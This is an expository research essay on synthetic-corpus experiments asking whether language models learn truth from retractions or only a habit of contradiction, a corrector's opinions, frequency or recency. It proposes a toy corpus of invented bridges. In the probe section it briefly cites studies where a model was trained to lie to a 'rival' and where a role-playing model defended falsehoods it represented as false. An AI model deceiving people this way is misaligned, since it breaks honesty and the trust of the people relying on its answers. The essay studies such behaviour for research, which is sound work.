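# Synthetic-corpus experiments on whether predictors learn truth from retractions

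## What the experiments ask and the terms they use

A language model learns by predicting text, and much of that text is wrong. Newspapers print corrections and journals retract papers, and sometimes the correction itself is wrong. A model that predicts such text well may have learned what is true, or it may have learned only that certain kinds of statements tend to be denied. Researchers use synthetic-corpus experiments to distinguish these possibilities. They write an artificial body of text (a corpus) about a small invented world in which they choose every fact, train a model on it, and check whether its predictions follow the facts or only the patterns in the text.

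A record in such a corpus might look like this:

> The bridge at Orlen opened in 1931.
>
> Notice: the bridge at Orlen did not open in 1931.
>
> *(Experimenter's file, not in the corpus: 1934.)*

The opening line is a *claim*, a statement in the corpus about one fact, which may be right or wrong. The notice is a *retraction*, a later statement that an earlier claim is false. Had the notice gone on to give 1934 as the year, it would be a *correction*, a retraction that also supplies a replacement answer. The year in the file is the *ground truth*. Now suppose the file gives 1931 instead. The two lines in the corpus stay the same to the letter, but the notice has become a *wrong retraction*, the retraction of a claim that was in fact true. (Usage varies: *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses "retraction" for a model taking back its own answer.)

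A *predictor* is a model trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Suppose one gives the notice a high probability after the claim. It could do so for several reasons. Perhaps the corpus also contains a ferry timetable from 1933 that still lists the Orlen crossing, and the predictor predicts a denial because the date is wrong. Perhaps most claims in the corpus draw a denial, and the predictor needs no information about bridges. Or perhaps the notices all come from a county archivist whose other writings date the bridge to 1934, and the predictor reproduces the archivist's opinions, right or wrong. All three methods do equally well on this record, so a high score at predicting retractions doesn't show which one the model has learned. Their predictions differ in cases where the archivist is wrong.

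### Predicting text, in training and in a prompt

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. During training, the model predicts each token in real text, and the *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss.

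A predictor's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the actual text, whether or not that text is true. If the archivist wrongly denies the 1931 date, a predictor that gave the denial a low probability has a high loss, even though the date was correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a newly trained model as an approximation to the distribution of its training text, including errors and half-truths.

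Tracking truth can still help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Where that holds, a model that infers early whether a passage is reliable can predict the rest with lower loss. Retractions may create a similar incentive to track truth, whose size depends on how often the retractions are right.

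The facts must also leave some trace in the text. For arbitrary facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model's rate of falsehoods should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of the birthdays wrong. A toy world therefore needs the ferry timetable as well as the bridge's opening date. If the corpus mentions the bridge only in the claim and the notice, nobody could recover the year from it, and a model's failure to do so would be uninformative.

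*Pretraining* is the first and largest round of this training, on a broad collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the result a base model, and points out that predicting documents well requires both facts about the world and models of the people who write. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a base model into an assistant. Experimenters use it to put new claims, and retractions of them, into a model that already handles English. In one variant, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they train the model on generated documents that take a chosen claim for granted.

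A claim can also appear in a model's *prompt*, the text that a user gives it to continue. The weights then stay the same, and the claim's effect ends with the prompt. Results from one setting do not simply carry over to the other. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and sentences about fictional celebrities. They fine-tuned the model on sentences that gave a name followed by a description, then tested whether it could produce the name from the description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning but nearly perfect when the whole dataset was in the prompt. The difference was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, at a rate above chance.

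A model can encounter a retraction in its prompt or in its training data. In a prompt, the denial may appear two lines below the claim, so the model can respond to both together. In training, the denial may come thousands of documents later, and it can affect the model's answers only by changing the weights. A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorised. Earlier work found that models keep the memorised answer more often when the topic is more frequent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats those experiments on more models and finds that the effect of frequency varies between them, and that rephrasing the question can substantially change how much a model relies on memory. Testing a model with only one prompt wording therefore gives weak evidence of what it learned in training.

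### The rival explanations

*Truth-tracking* means that predictions depend on the ground truth even where claims and retractions contradict it. To meet this standard, a model must keep 1931 when that is the true year and the notice denies it, using the timetable and whatever else the corpus contains. Dropping 1931 after reading a right retraction is not enough, because a model that simply trusted the notice would do the same.

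The *contradiction pattern* is a learned tendency to expect a denial after a claim, or to accept the last statement, regardless of what is true. A predictor can follow it without remembering any particular fact. When most retractions are correct, the pattern also gives mostly correct answers, so a corpus with only correct retractions can't be used to detect it.

The remaining possibility is that the model has learned what a particular corrector believes. Andreas shows in a small experiment that a predictor can do this. In his imaginary encyclopedia, some authors believe one set of propositions, A, others believe a different set, B, and a third group believes both, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, with nothing in them to identify the author, and trained a small recurrent network (an older type of language model) to predict them.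 Given the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new document, a linear classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Nothing in that experiment made either set A or set B correct. The network predicted well just by inferring who was writing and continuing as that author would. Andreas concludes that if a model has learned from authors with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition; the beliefs belong to whichever author it is modelling at the time. Similarly, a predictor could represent the archivist's date for the bridge without having a belief of its own about the date, and testing for this requires an archivist whose mistakes are known.

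If the archivist gets every date wrong by the same three years, the mistakes are *coherent errors*, wrong answers that all follow one false rule, and a predictor can learn that rule as easily as it could learn the facts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory data failed to filter out the false answers in every condition where those answers followed a single coherent rule, at every model size tested. So a model that prefers true answers to randomly scattered false ones may be preferring whatever is regular.

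Two simpler explanations involve neither truth nor correctors. One is how often a claim is mentioned. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the number of times a fact occurs in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. Repetition also matters within prompts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from private individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible version could reverse the preference. A claim that appears fifty times in a corpus and is retracted once may survive simply because it is repeated more often. If true claims outnumber false ones, a model that tracks only frequency will appear to track truth.

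The other is recency. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, each about different people under made-up names. Classifiers reading the model's internal state could then tell names in the earliest set from names in the latest with over 90% accuracy, even for names the classifiers had not trained on. After thirty more passes over all six sets shuffled together, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The model thus keeps something like a record of when it learned things. It is unknown whether the model uses this record to settle contradictions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test contradictory statements, and they do not claim that models use the information in ordinary operation. But a retraction always comes after its claim within a document, and often in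 training too, so a model that preferred the latest statement would behave much like one that had learned to take account of retractions.

Frequency and recency can favor different answers. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked at 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name, between 4% and 10%, depending on the model, showed a clear conflict, in which the model preferred the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one. One proposed reason is that the older name had occurred more often in training, though Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly. Their result does show that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the right information, so a model that keeps repeating a retracted claim may still have learned about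 the retraction.

### Why the corpora are synthetic

In natural text, these explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues build a toy world because truth in ordinary text is correlated with style, topic and frequency, so a researcher looking for truth in a model trained on it may find one of those instead. For example, *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting information preferred the version written like a newspaper or a scientific report. The paper's hypothesis is that models learn to favour these features because texts that have them usually agree with the rest of the data. A real retraction notice is also a formal document from an established source, so a model that gives up a claim after reading one may be responding to its style or source.

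An experimenter who writes the corpus can remove these stand-ins by giving right and wrong retractions identical wording, mentioning true and false claims equally often, and randomizing the order. A *marker*, meaning a word, tag or notice that signals the reliability of the text beside it, appears only where the experimenter puts one. Invented vocabulary keeps the model from relying on what it already knows. For example, Lampinen and colleagues trained on sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which no earlier document could have confirmed or contradicted.

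In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, each subject has one correct attribute, which is replaced by a random one in a small share of the examples. The correct attribute is therefore also the frequent one, and they acknowledge that "truth" in their set-up means what is frequent in the training data. They also note that real falsehoods are seldom random, since people get things wrong in particular ways. A toy result shows that a predictor *can* learn something under stated conditions, but not how closely those conditions resemble the text that large models train on.

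### What a truth probe reads

The most direct way to test a model is to ask it whether a statement is true. In one common method, which *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses for comparison, researchers show the model a statement with the options "correct" and "incorrect" and measure the probability it gives each. But a model may answer in character or repeat what the last speaker said, so many experiments also look at *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses activations to label statements true or false. Researchers train it on activations recorded while the model processes statements whose truth they already know. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reached 94% accuracy on plain true and false statements using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B.

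A probe's result can differ from the model's answer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives this as its reason for probing, since training might teach a model to act as if a claim were true while representing it differently from known facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found such a gap in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, and the model identified itself as the character in 98% of answers. On a scale where 0 is the average score for statements the model represents as false and 1 the average for those it represents as true, falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods 14% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which a model encoded the right answer while giving a wrong one.

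A probe finds whatever separates the two sets of statements it was fitted to, and truth may not be the only difference between them. Its output should therefore not be assumed to show what the model really believes when the model's answer differs. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, and the second possibility would make frequency a potential explanation again. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes failed to generalize even to negated sentences. This is a particular problem for research on retractions, because a retraction is a negated sentence.

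In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, then fitted a truth probe on only the ally conversations, where the true bit and the expected answer always match. On the rival conversations the probe scored 0.006, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so it had the truth almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many examples. A similar problem arises with retractions if every true claim in the fitting data stands and every false one has been retracted. The data then cannot show whether the probe has learned "true" or "not retracted", so its reading on a wrongly retracted claim is ambiguous. Adding wrong retractions to the fitting data removes that ambiguity, but a good score then shows only that the truth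 can be recovered from the activations, not that the model uses it to predict the next word.

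## What an ideal predictor gains from corrections that are sometimes wrong

Simple arithmetic shows how much an ideal predictor gains from knowing the truth when it predicts retractions. An ideal predictor is one that has learned every probability in its corpus exactly.

Take a world in which every question has two possible answers, so that the bridge at Orlen opened in either 1931 or 1934. A claim is right with probability 0.8. The county archivist checks each claim and retracts it with probability 0.7 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. (These numbers are illustrative and come from no published experiment.) Out of 100 typical claims:

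| | Retracted | Left standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Right claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All claims | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The archivist retracts 22% of all claims. Of the claims he retracts, 64% (14 in 22) are wrong, compared with 8% (6 in 78) of the claims he leaves alone.

### How much the truth is worth

Suppose a predictor has just processed a claim and must give the probability that a retraction follows. If it cannot tell right claims from wrong ones, its best choice is always 0.22, the overall retraction rate. Its log loss is then 2.18 bits when a retraction appears and 0.36 bits when none does, an average of 0.76. A predictor that knows which claims are wrong can give 0.7 after those and 0.1 after the others. Its average loss is 0.88 bits on wrong claims and 0.47 on right ones, or 0.55 overall. Knowing which claims are wrong therefore saves about 0.21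 bits per claim.

This saving is the *mutual information* between retraction and wrongness. Write h(p) for −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the lowest average loss anyone can achieve on an event of probability p. Then the saving is

h(0.22) − [0.2 × h(0.7) + 0.8 × h(0.1)] ≈ 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21 bits.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of extra information as the best achievable loss without it minus the best achievable loss with it. The paper proves that when the outcome has three or more possible values, mutual information is the only such measure, up to a scale factor, under which processing the data cannot increase the benefit. A retraction either appears or doesn't, and with only two outcomes, other measures also have this property. But developers train language models on logarithmic loss, so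 mutual information is still the right measure of the pressure that training exerts.

The informed predictor does better on average, but not on every claim. On the 8 right claims that the archivist wrongly retracts, it loses 3.32 bits each, against 2.18 for the uninformed predictor. It also does worse on the 6 wrong claims that the archivist fails to retract. It makes up for these losses on the other 86 claims. Each wrong retraction therefore raises the loss of a model that knows the truth, even though that knowledge lowers its loss over the whole corpus.

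A predictor also gains from learning how often the archivist retracts claims. If it gave a retraction even odds, it would lose 1 bit per claim. Learning that he retracts 22% of claims saves 0.24 bits, slightly more than learning the truth then saves. A real network might well learn this base rate long before it learned any facts, because the base rate is a single number and the truth requires a separate fact for every claim. It might stop there if its capacity or its data ran out.

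The saving of 0.21 bits is also a maximum. If the corpus contains evidence, such as the ferry timetable, that correctly indicates whether a claim is right 90% of the time, a predictor that uses it perfectly saves 0.12 bits. The saving also comes only once per claim, however long the text is, so over a record of thirty tokens, 0.21 bits averages 0.007 bits per token. An ideal predictor would still capture a gain this small, but a real one may not.

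### When most retractions are wrong

It would be natural to expect the incentive to disappear once most retractions are wrong. It doesn't, because its size depends on how differently the archivist treats right and wrong claims. Keep his rate for wrong claims at 0.7 and let his rate for right claims rise:

| Chance that he retracts a right claim | Share of all claims retracted | Share of retracted claims that are wrong | Bits saved by knowing the truth | Accuracy of believing the last statement |
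|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 64% | 0.21 | 86% |
| 0.175 | 28% | 50% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 47% | 0.13 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 30% | 0.04 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 20% | 0 | 38% |

When both rates are 0.7, retractions are unrelated to the truth and knowing it saves nothing. The same holds for any other rate, so long as it is equal for right and wrong claims. (Above 0.7 the saving returns, because an archivist who mostly denies true claims is informative as well.)

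Wrong retractions become the majority much earlier, once the rate r at which right claims are retracted passes 0.175. Right claims outnumber wrong ones by four to one, and 70% of wrong claims are retracted, so the two kinds of retraction are equally common when 0.8 × r = 0.2 × 0.7. At r = 0.2, a retraction raises the chance that a claim is wrong from 20% to 47%. This is evidence against the claim but not enough to reject it. Knowing the truth still saves 0.13 bits at this rate.

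Rates between 0.175 and 0.7 are useful for distinguishing a model that tracks the truth from one that believes the last statement. Below 0.175, someone who accepts every retraction answers more questions correctly than someone who ignores them all (86% against 80% at a rate of 0.1), so a model that learned to accept retractions would look well informed. Above 0.175, accepting every retraction is worse than ignoring them, but knowing the facts still helps predict the text.

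Overall accuracy is nonetheless a poor test. At a rate of 0.2, the archivist retracts 30 claims in 100, of which 14 are wrong and 16 are right. A model that always accepts the last statement rejects all 30 and scores 47% on them, while a model that ignores retractions keeps all 30 and scores 53%. A truth-tracking model rejects the 14 and keeps the 16. An experimenter can see the difference only by scoring rightly and wrongly retracted claims separately.

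### A corrector with mistaken beliefs

So far the archivist's mistakes have been random slips. Now suppose he has an opinion on every question, and retracts a claim with probability 0.7 if it conflicts with his opinion and 0.1 if it agrees. Say he believes the bridge opened in 1934, but it actually opened in 1931. He will probably retract a claim that it opened in 1931 and leave a claim that it opened in 1934 alone. His decision depends only on his opinion, so a predictor that already knows his opinion can't predict his retractions any better by also knowing the true year.

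Jiao and colleagues' measure extends to this case. When a predictor already has some information, the benefit of more is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the new information reveals about the outcome beyond what the old information did. Given the claim and the archivist's opinion, the conditional mutual information between the truth and the retraction is exactly zero, so also knowing the truth would not improve an ideal predictor's forecast of the retraction.

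Most correctors are right about many things, which makes it harder to separate the truth from their opinions. If the archivist's opinions are correct on 90% of questions, and his errors are unrelated to which claims are wrong, knowing the truth saves the predictor 0.12 bits per claim and knowing his opinions saves 0.24. The truth helps only as an imperfect guide to his opinions. Half of his retractions are still wrong, again because right claims are so much more common than wrong ones. If his opinions were no better than coin flips, knowing the truth would save nothing and knowing his opinions would save 0.30 bits per claim.

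What an ideal predictor learns in this world depends on what the corpus reveals. If the archivist's other writings reveal his opinions, the predictor can use those, as Andreas's network did with the authors in its training corpus. If the corpus contains evidence of the facts but not of his opinions, the truth is the best substitute. A model might therefore track the truth in one corpus and the archivist's opinions in another, even if the archivist and his retractions are the same in both.

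A reader who understands a source's bias can sometimes recover the facts from its reports. *The Price of a Familiar Perspective* (2026) models a source with a fixed slant that reports on a new situation in each period. The reader knows how accurate the source is but not which way it leans. Once she learns the slant, she can subtract it. She can learn it because she already knows that the situations average zero, so a steady offset in the reports must come from the source. A predictor trained only on the reports does not start with that knowledge.

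Adding more correctors makes the facts more useful to a predictor. If ten archivists make errors independently, knowing the truth helps to predict the opinions of all ten, and it is the best available guide to an eleventh whose opinions the predictor has never encountered. The facts are then what the archivists' opinions have in common, and statisticians have studied for decades whether a predictor can recover them from that agreement.

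### What testimony alone cannot settle

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true answers from several imperfect reports of what they had said. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their model, in which the true answer is a hidden variable and the reports are independent of one another once that answer is fixed. The method must infer both the answers and the reporters' error rates from the reports alone. This is possible only if the error rates are *identifiable*, meaning that no two different sets of rates would produce the same distribution of reports.

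With a single archivist, a predictor can't work out from the corpus how many claims are wrong or how often he makes mistakes. He retracts 22% of claims, which fits the original world, where 20% of claims are wrong. It also fits a world where 22% are wrong and he never makes a mistake, one where half are wrong and he retracts 34% of those and 10% of the rest, and one where he retracts 22% of claims at random. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the same problem for datasets with one unreliable label per item. Many combinations of true answers and error rates explain the labels equally well, so a researcher has to add an assumption to choose between them.

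Bonald and Combes (2016) analyze the case of more witnesses in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*. In their model, every question has two equally likely answers, and witnesses err independently. A witness's *reliability* is twice the chance of a correct answer, minus one, so a perfect witness scores 1, a coin flip 0, and a witness who is always wrong −1. The rate at which two witnesses agree depends only on the product of their reliabilities. If they agree 74% of the time, that product is 0.48, so one could be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, or one 98% and the other 75%.

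A third witness removes most of this uncertainty. Suppose A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 70%, and B and C 65%. The products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's reliability:

0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

A's reliability is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. Either A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, or they are right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time and the true answer to every question is the opposite one. Both cases produce the same testimony, so more testimony cannot distinguish them.

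This limit doesn't depend on the two answers being equally likely. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, restate a more general theorem based on work by Kruskal (1977) and Allman and colleagues (2009). Three informative reports per item, independent given the truth, are enough to recover every reporter's error rates up to a permutation of the hidden classes. For a two-valued fact, that means up to a swap of "true" and "false". Egami and Shin need a separate "anchoring rule" to decide which class is which, such as assuming that a chosen reporter says "yes" more often when the answer is yes than when it is no.

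Economists face the same obstacle in designing payments for honest reports that nobody can check. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes a group that calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". Their reports have the same joint distribution as honest ones, so a payment rule that compares only the reports cannot distinguish the two. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) proves a version of this: without prior knowledge, no truthful payment scheme can reward honesty strictly more than every consistent relabelling. Economists can often accept this limit. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) calls such a swap exceedingly unlikely, because people would have to coordinate on it.

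That reassurance doesn't carry over to predictors, because a variable inside a network has no name attached and can be the wrong way round without anyone coordinating it. The two worlds with witnesses A, B and C have identical texts, so training on either one produces the same predictor. If that predictor favours the true answers in the first world, it favours the false ones in the second. It may have sorted all the answers correctly into two groups, but nothing in its training indicated which group was true. A truth probe can't identify the true group either, since the researcher supplies its "true" and "false" labels.

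### What can anchor the truth

The ambiguity is a single choice for the whole corpus, so a small amount of outside information can settle it. Usually this is the assumption that witnesses are right on average. Bonald and Combes prove that reliabilities are identifiable if at least three witnesses are informative and the sum of all reliabilities is positive. If the sum is positive but small, telling truth from falsehood can take a great deal of data. Their hard case has two good witnesses, two equally bad ones who tend to contradict them, and a crowd only slightly better than chance. Swapping the good pair with the bad pair barely changes the testimony. A predictor would face much the same problem in a corpus with two opposed camps and few other sources.

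*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) mentions the option of defining the ground truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, which makes the majority right by definition. That may be good enough for some labelling jobs, but a retraction experiment that used this definition could not distinguish a model that had learned the truth from one that had learned only what most people believe.

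Majorities can also be wrong in ways that nobody can detect from their votes. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most said yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, and the paper constructs two idealised questions where it cannot help. On each, two thirds of the voters say yes with confidence 2/3, and the others say no with confidence 5/6. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, because the voters' background information differs between the two questions.

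Their remedy is to ask people how they expect others to vote, and to choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Those who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew better expected to be outnumbered, so "no" got more votes than predicted. Across 490 items, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. A corpus could contain similar information in remarks such as "most people think the bridge opened in 1934". But the remedy works only if people have a fair idea of how others would answer and at least some of them know the truth.

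The results so far require witnesses whose errors are not all shared. Fifty documents that copy one mistaken almanac count as a single witness. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the assumption of independence because language models share training data and may therefore make the same mistakes. Without that assumption, the reports cannot narrow down the share of items that is truly positive, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, because any share would fit the data if the reports had the same distribution for positive and negative items. A majority of such reporters is also weak evidence. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling many language-model answers gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times as much computation.

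Chen and colleagues recover some information by calibrating reporters against outside evidence. Their formula applies directly to the archivist. Suppose an independent check shows that he retracts at least 70% of wrong claims and leaves at least 90% of right ones alone. Since he retracts 22% of all claims, the share of wrong claims must be between (0.22 + 0.9 − 1)/0.9 and 0.22/0.7, or between 13% and 31%. This range includes the true value of 20%, but it doesn't show which claims are wrong.

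A few independently known facts can help a predictor work out how reliable its sources are. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes methods that rely on "anchor points", items whose labels are guaranteed to be correct. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) uses a logical model of conflicting reports to show how a known fact about one case can affect conclusions about another. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a certain condition, which proves only that they can't both be experts on it. Then a fully reliable source contradicts one of them about whether a different patient has the condition. That doctor is therefore not an expert on it, so his opinion of the first patient deserves less weight, even though the reliable source said nothing about that patient.

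Events that depend on the fact can also be evidence for it, and a text corpus can record them without anyone stating the fact itself. For example, to use the 1933 ferry timetable as evidence against a 1931 opening, a predictor must first learn that ferries stop when bridges open, which it can learn from other towns whose dates are undisputed. It can then use the timetable to judge which witnesses to trust about Orlen, even if they are outnumbered. This works only if the ferry company wrote the timetable from its own records. If the archivist compiled it later from his own list of opening dates, it is only evidence of his opinion.

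## Designing a toy corpus that separates truth from a habit of contradiction

A corpus that can separate truth-tracking from the contradiction pattern needs some wrong retractions, as well as evidence of the facts that doesn't come from the person issuing the retractions. Published experiments contain most of the parts for such a corpus, and one experiment includes unreliable statements about what is true.

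### A published corpus with unreliable labels

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) studied how to change what a trained model asserts about a single fact. They wanted a corpus whose contents they knew exactly, so they took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated ten short sentences for each, such as "Arthur Green educated at" followed by the name of a school. At least six of the ten gave the right answer. Ten more sentences per fact called a statement true or false, and some of these labels were wrong too.

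A network with 83 million parameters memorised more than 90% of the facts but apparently learned them separately from the true/false labels. Hase and colleagues compared the probability it gave to a school after a person's name with the probability it gave to "true" after a full statement naming that school. These probabilities would match in a consistent model, but they differed by 0.40 on average, even though the network had also memorised the true/false sentences.

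The network also failed to update its answers about facts that depended on an edited one. In this corpus, a person's school affects their likely occupation. Hase and colleagues edited the trained network to give people different schools. When the new school should have changed a person's most likely occupation, the network gave the new occupation only 1% of the time.

This corpus can't show whether a model tracks truth through wrong retractions. Its labels aren't replies to earlier claims, and the right answer to every question is also the most frequent one, so a model that learned only the most frequent answers would do as well as one that tracked the truth. But the results do show a risk for retraction experiments, since a small network may learn a fact and still not use it to predict a denial.

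### The towns and their documents

The numbers in this proposed design are choices or calculations, not results. The world has 10,000 invented towns with one bridge each, and a program picks each bridge's opening year at random from 1900 to 1949. Tables of this size are common. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), for example, used 10,000 invented people, with 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities and 100 jobs.

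In most datasets of this kind, the facts are independent. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives this as a reason for using invented biographies, since a right answer must come from memory rather than reasoning if no fact follows from another. A retraction experiment can't keep all its facts independent, because the truth must leave some trace besides the claims. So the program also writes one consequence of each date, such as "Orlen celebrated the fiftieth anniversary of its bridge in 1984." It computes the anniversary from the table of true dates, never from a claim or the archivist's notices. The ferry timetable in the earlier examples would be less suitable because it mentions 1933, which is a possible opening year and would add a stray mention of a wrong answer. The anniversaries avoid this problem because they all fall between 1950 and 1999.

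A county survey, which is always right, lists the opening years of some bridges. The network can learn from it that anniversaries come fifty years after openings. The survey also establishes which claims are true; without it, the labels "true" and "false" could be swapped. The experimenter can also use survey entries to question the network. Suppose the corpus contains a false claim about Orlen, and the prompt is "The bridge at Orlen opened in". A perfect predictor would repeat the false claim, because that is how the sentence continued in training. If the prompt is instead the start of a survey entry, a predictor that knows the true year should give it.

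As in the earlier calculations, 80% of claims are right and the archivist retracts 70% of the wrong ones. The experimenter varies r, the rate at which the archivist retracts right claims, between corpora. Each wrong claim names one of the other 49 years at random. The archivist's retraction notices have the same wording whether the retraction is right or wrong. Each record appears in five wordings, always with the same outcome, because a network that sees only one wording may memorise the sentence without learning the fact.

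The towns fall into five groups:

| Towns | Number | Anniversary | Survey entry | Claim | Retractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 3,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disputed | 4,000 | Yes | No | Yes | At the set rates |
| Undocumented | 1,000 | No | No | Yes | At the set rates |
| Outside the county | 1,000 | Yes | No | Yes | Never |
| Held out | 1,000 | Yes | No | Only in tests | Only in tests |

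The surveyed towns have no claims, so the network can't learn from the survey how to settle a conflict between a claim and an anniversary. At r = 0.2, the disputed towns should include about 640 right claims and 560 wrong ones that the archivist retracts, and about 2,560 right claims and 240 wrong ones that he does not retract.

The held-out towns are necessary because the network sees each training record many times and may memorise which ones contain a notice. For the same reason, the experimenter holds out some pairings of claim and town. If training contained a wrong claim about Orlen and its retraction, a test can present the right year instead. A network that has learned only that records about Orlen contain notices will predict another one. *Formality is Favored* divided its facts similarly, using one set to show which source agreed with the rest of the data and a separate set to test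 which source the model then preferred.

A sensible first version would put the anniversary in the same document as the claim, so that the network only has to compare two lines of text. If it succeeds there but fails when the anniversary is in another document, its difficulty is in combining documents, and the failure is little evidence about whether retractions encourage it to track truth.

### Tests and predictions

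The experimenter needs more than one form of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on statements about invented entities, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. It then tested each fact by asking for the cure, asking whether the right cure was correct, and asking whether a wrong cure was correct. The last question detects a model that answers yes to everything. None of these questions appeared in training, but a network trained only on bridge records would not be able to answer a form of question it had never seen, so here the survey must include yes/no entries for the surveyed towns.

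The table gives the predictions of the three main explanations. The third column of predictions assumes that the archivist has settled opinions and that the corpus reveals them.

| Test | Truth-tracking | Contradiction pattern | The archivist's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a notice after a new claim about a held-out town (r = 0.1) | 0.7 if the claim is wrong, 0.1 if it is right | 0.22 either way | 0.7 if the claim conflicts with his opinion, 0.1 if it agrees |
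| Survey entry after a wrong retraction | The true year | Any year except the claimed one | The year he believes |
| Survey entry after someone retracts the retraction | The true year, however long the chain | The claimed year returns, then goes again with the next notice | The year he believes |
| Yes/no answers about claims as r passes 17.5% | Right at every rate | Less and less accurate: 86% at r = 0.1, 62% at r = 0.4 | In line with his opinions at every rate |
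| Arbitrary token in place of the notice | No change | No change if the habit comes from this corpus; it disappears if it comes from ordinary English | No change |
| Corrections that follow one false rule | True years in the survey | The last year stated | Years that follow his rule, even for towns he has never corrected |

The simplest measurement is the probability that the network gives to the word "Notice" after a claim. If that probability is the same for right and wrong claims, the network isn't using the facts to predict retractions. A difference rules out a bare contradiction pattern, but if the archivist's opinions are mostly correct, it doesn't show whether the network is using the truth or his opinions.

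The survey entry after a wrong retraction is more informative, but it has to be compared with other cases. Suppose the true year is 1931, the claim gives 1931, and the archivist denies it. A network that ignores retractions and repeats whatever was claimed will correctly answer 1931 without having learned anything about the truth. The 240 wrong claims that the archivist left standing distinguish this network from one that tracks truth, because it will repeat the false year for those towns, while a truth-tracking network will give the year that fits the anniversary. The experimenter should therefore report four scores, for right and wrong claims with and without a notice, since only a truth-tracking network would score high on all four.

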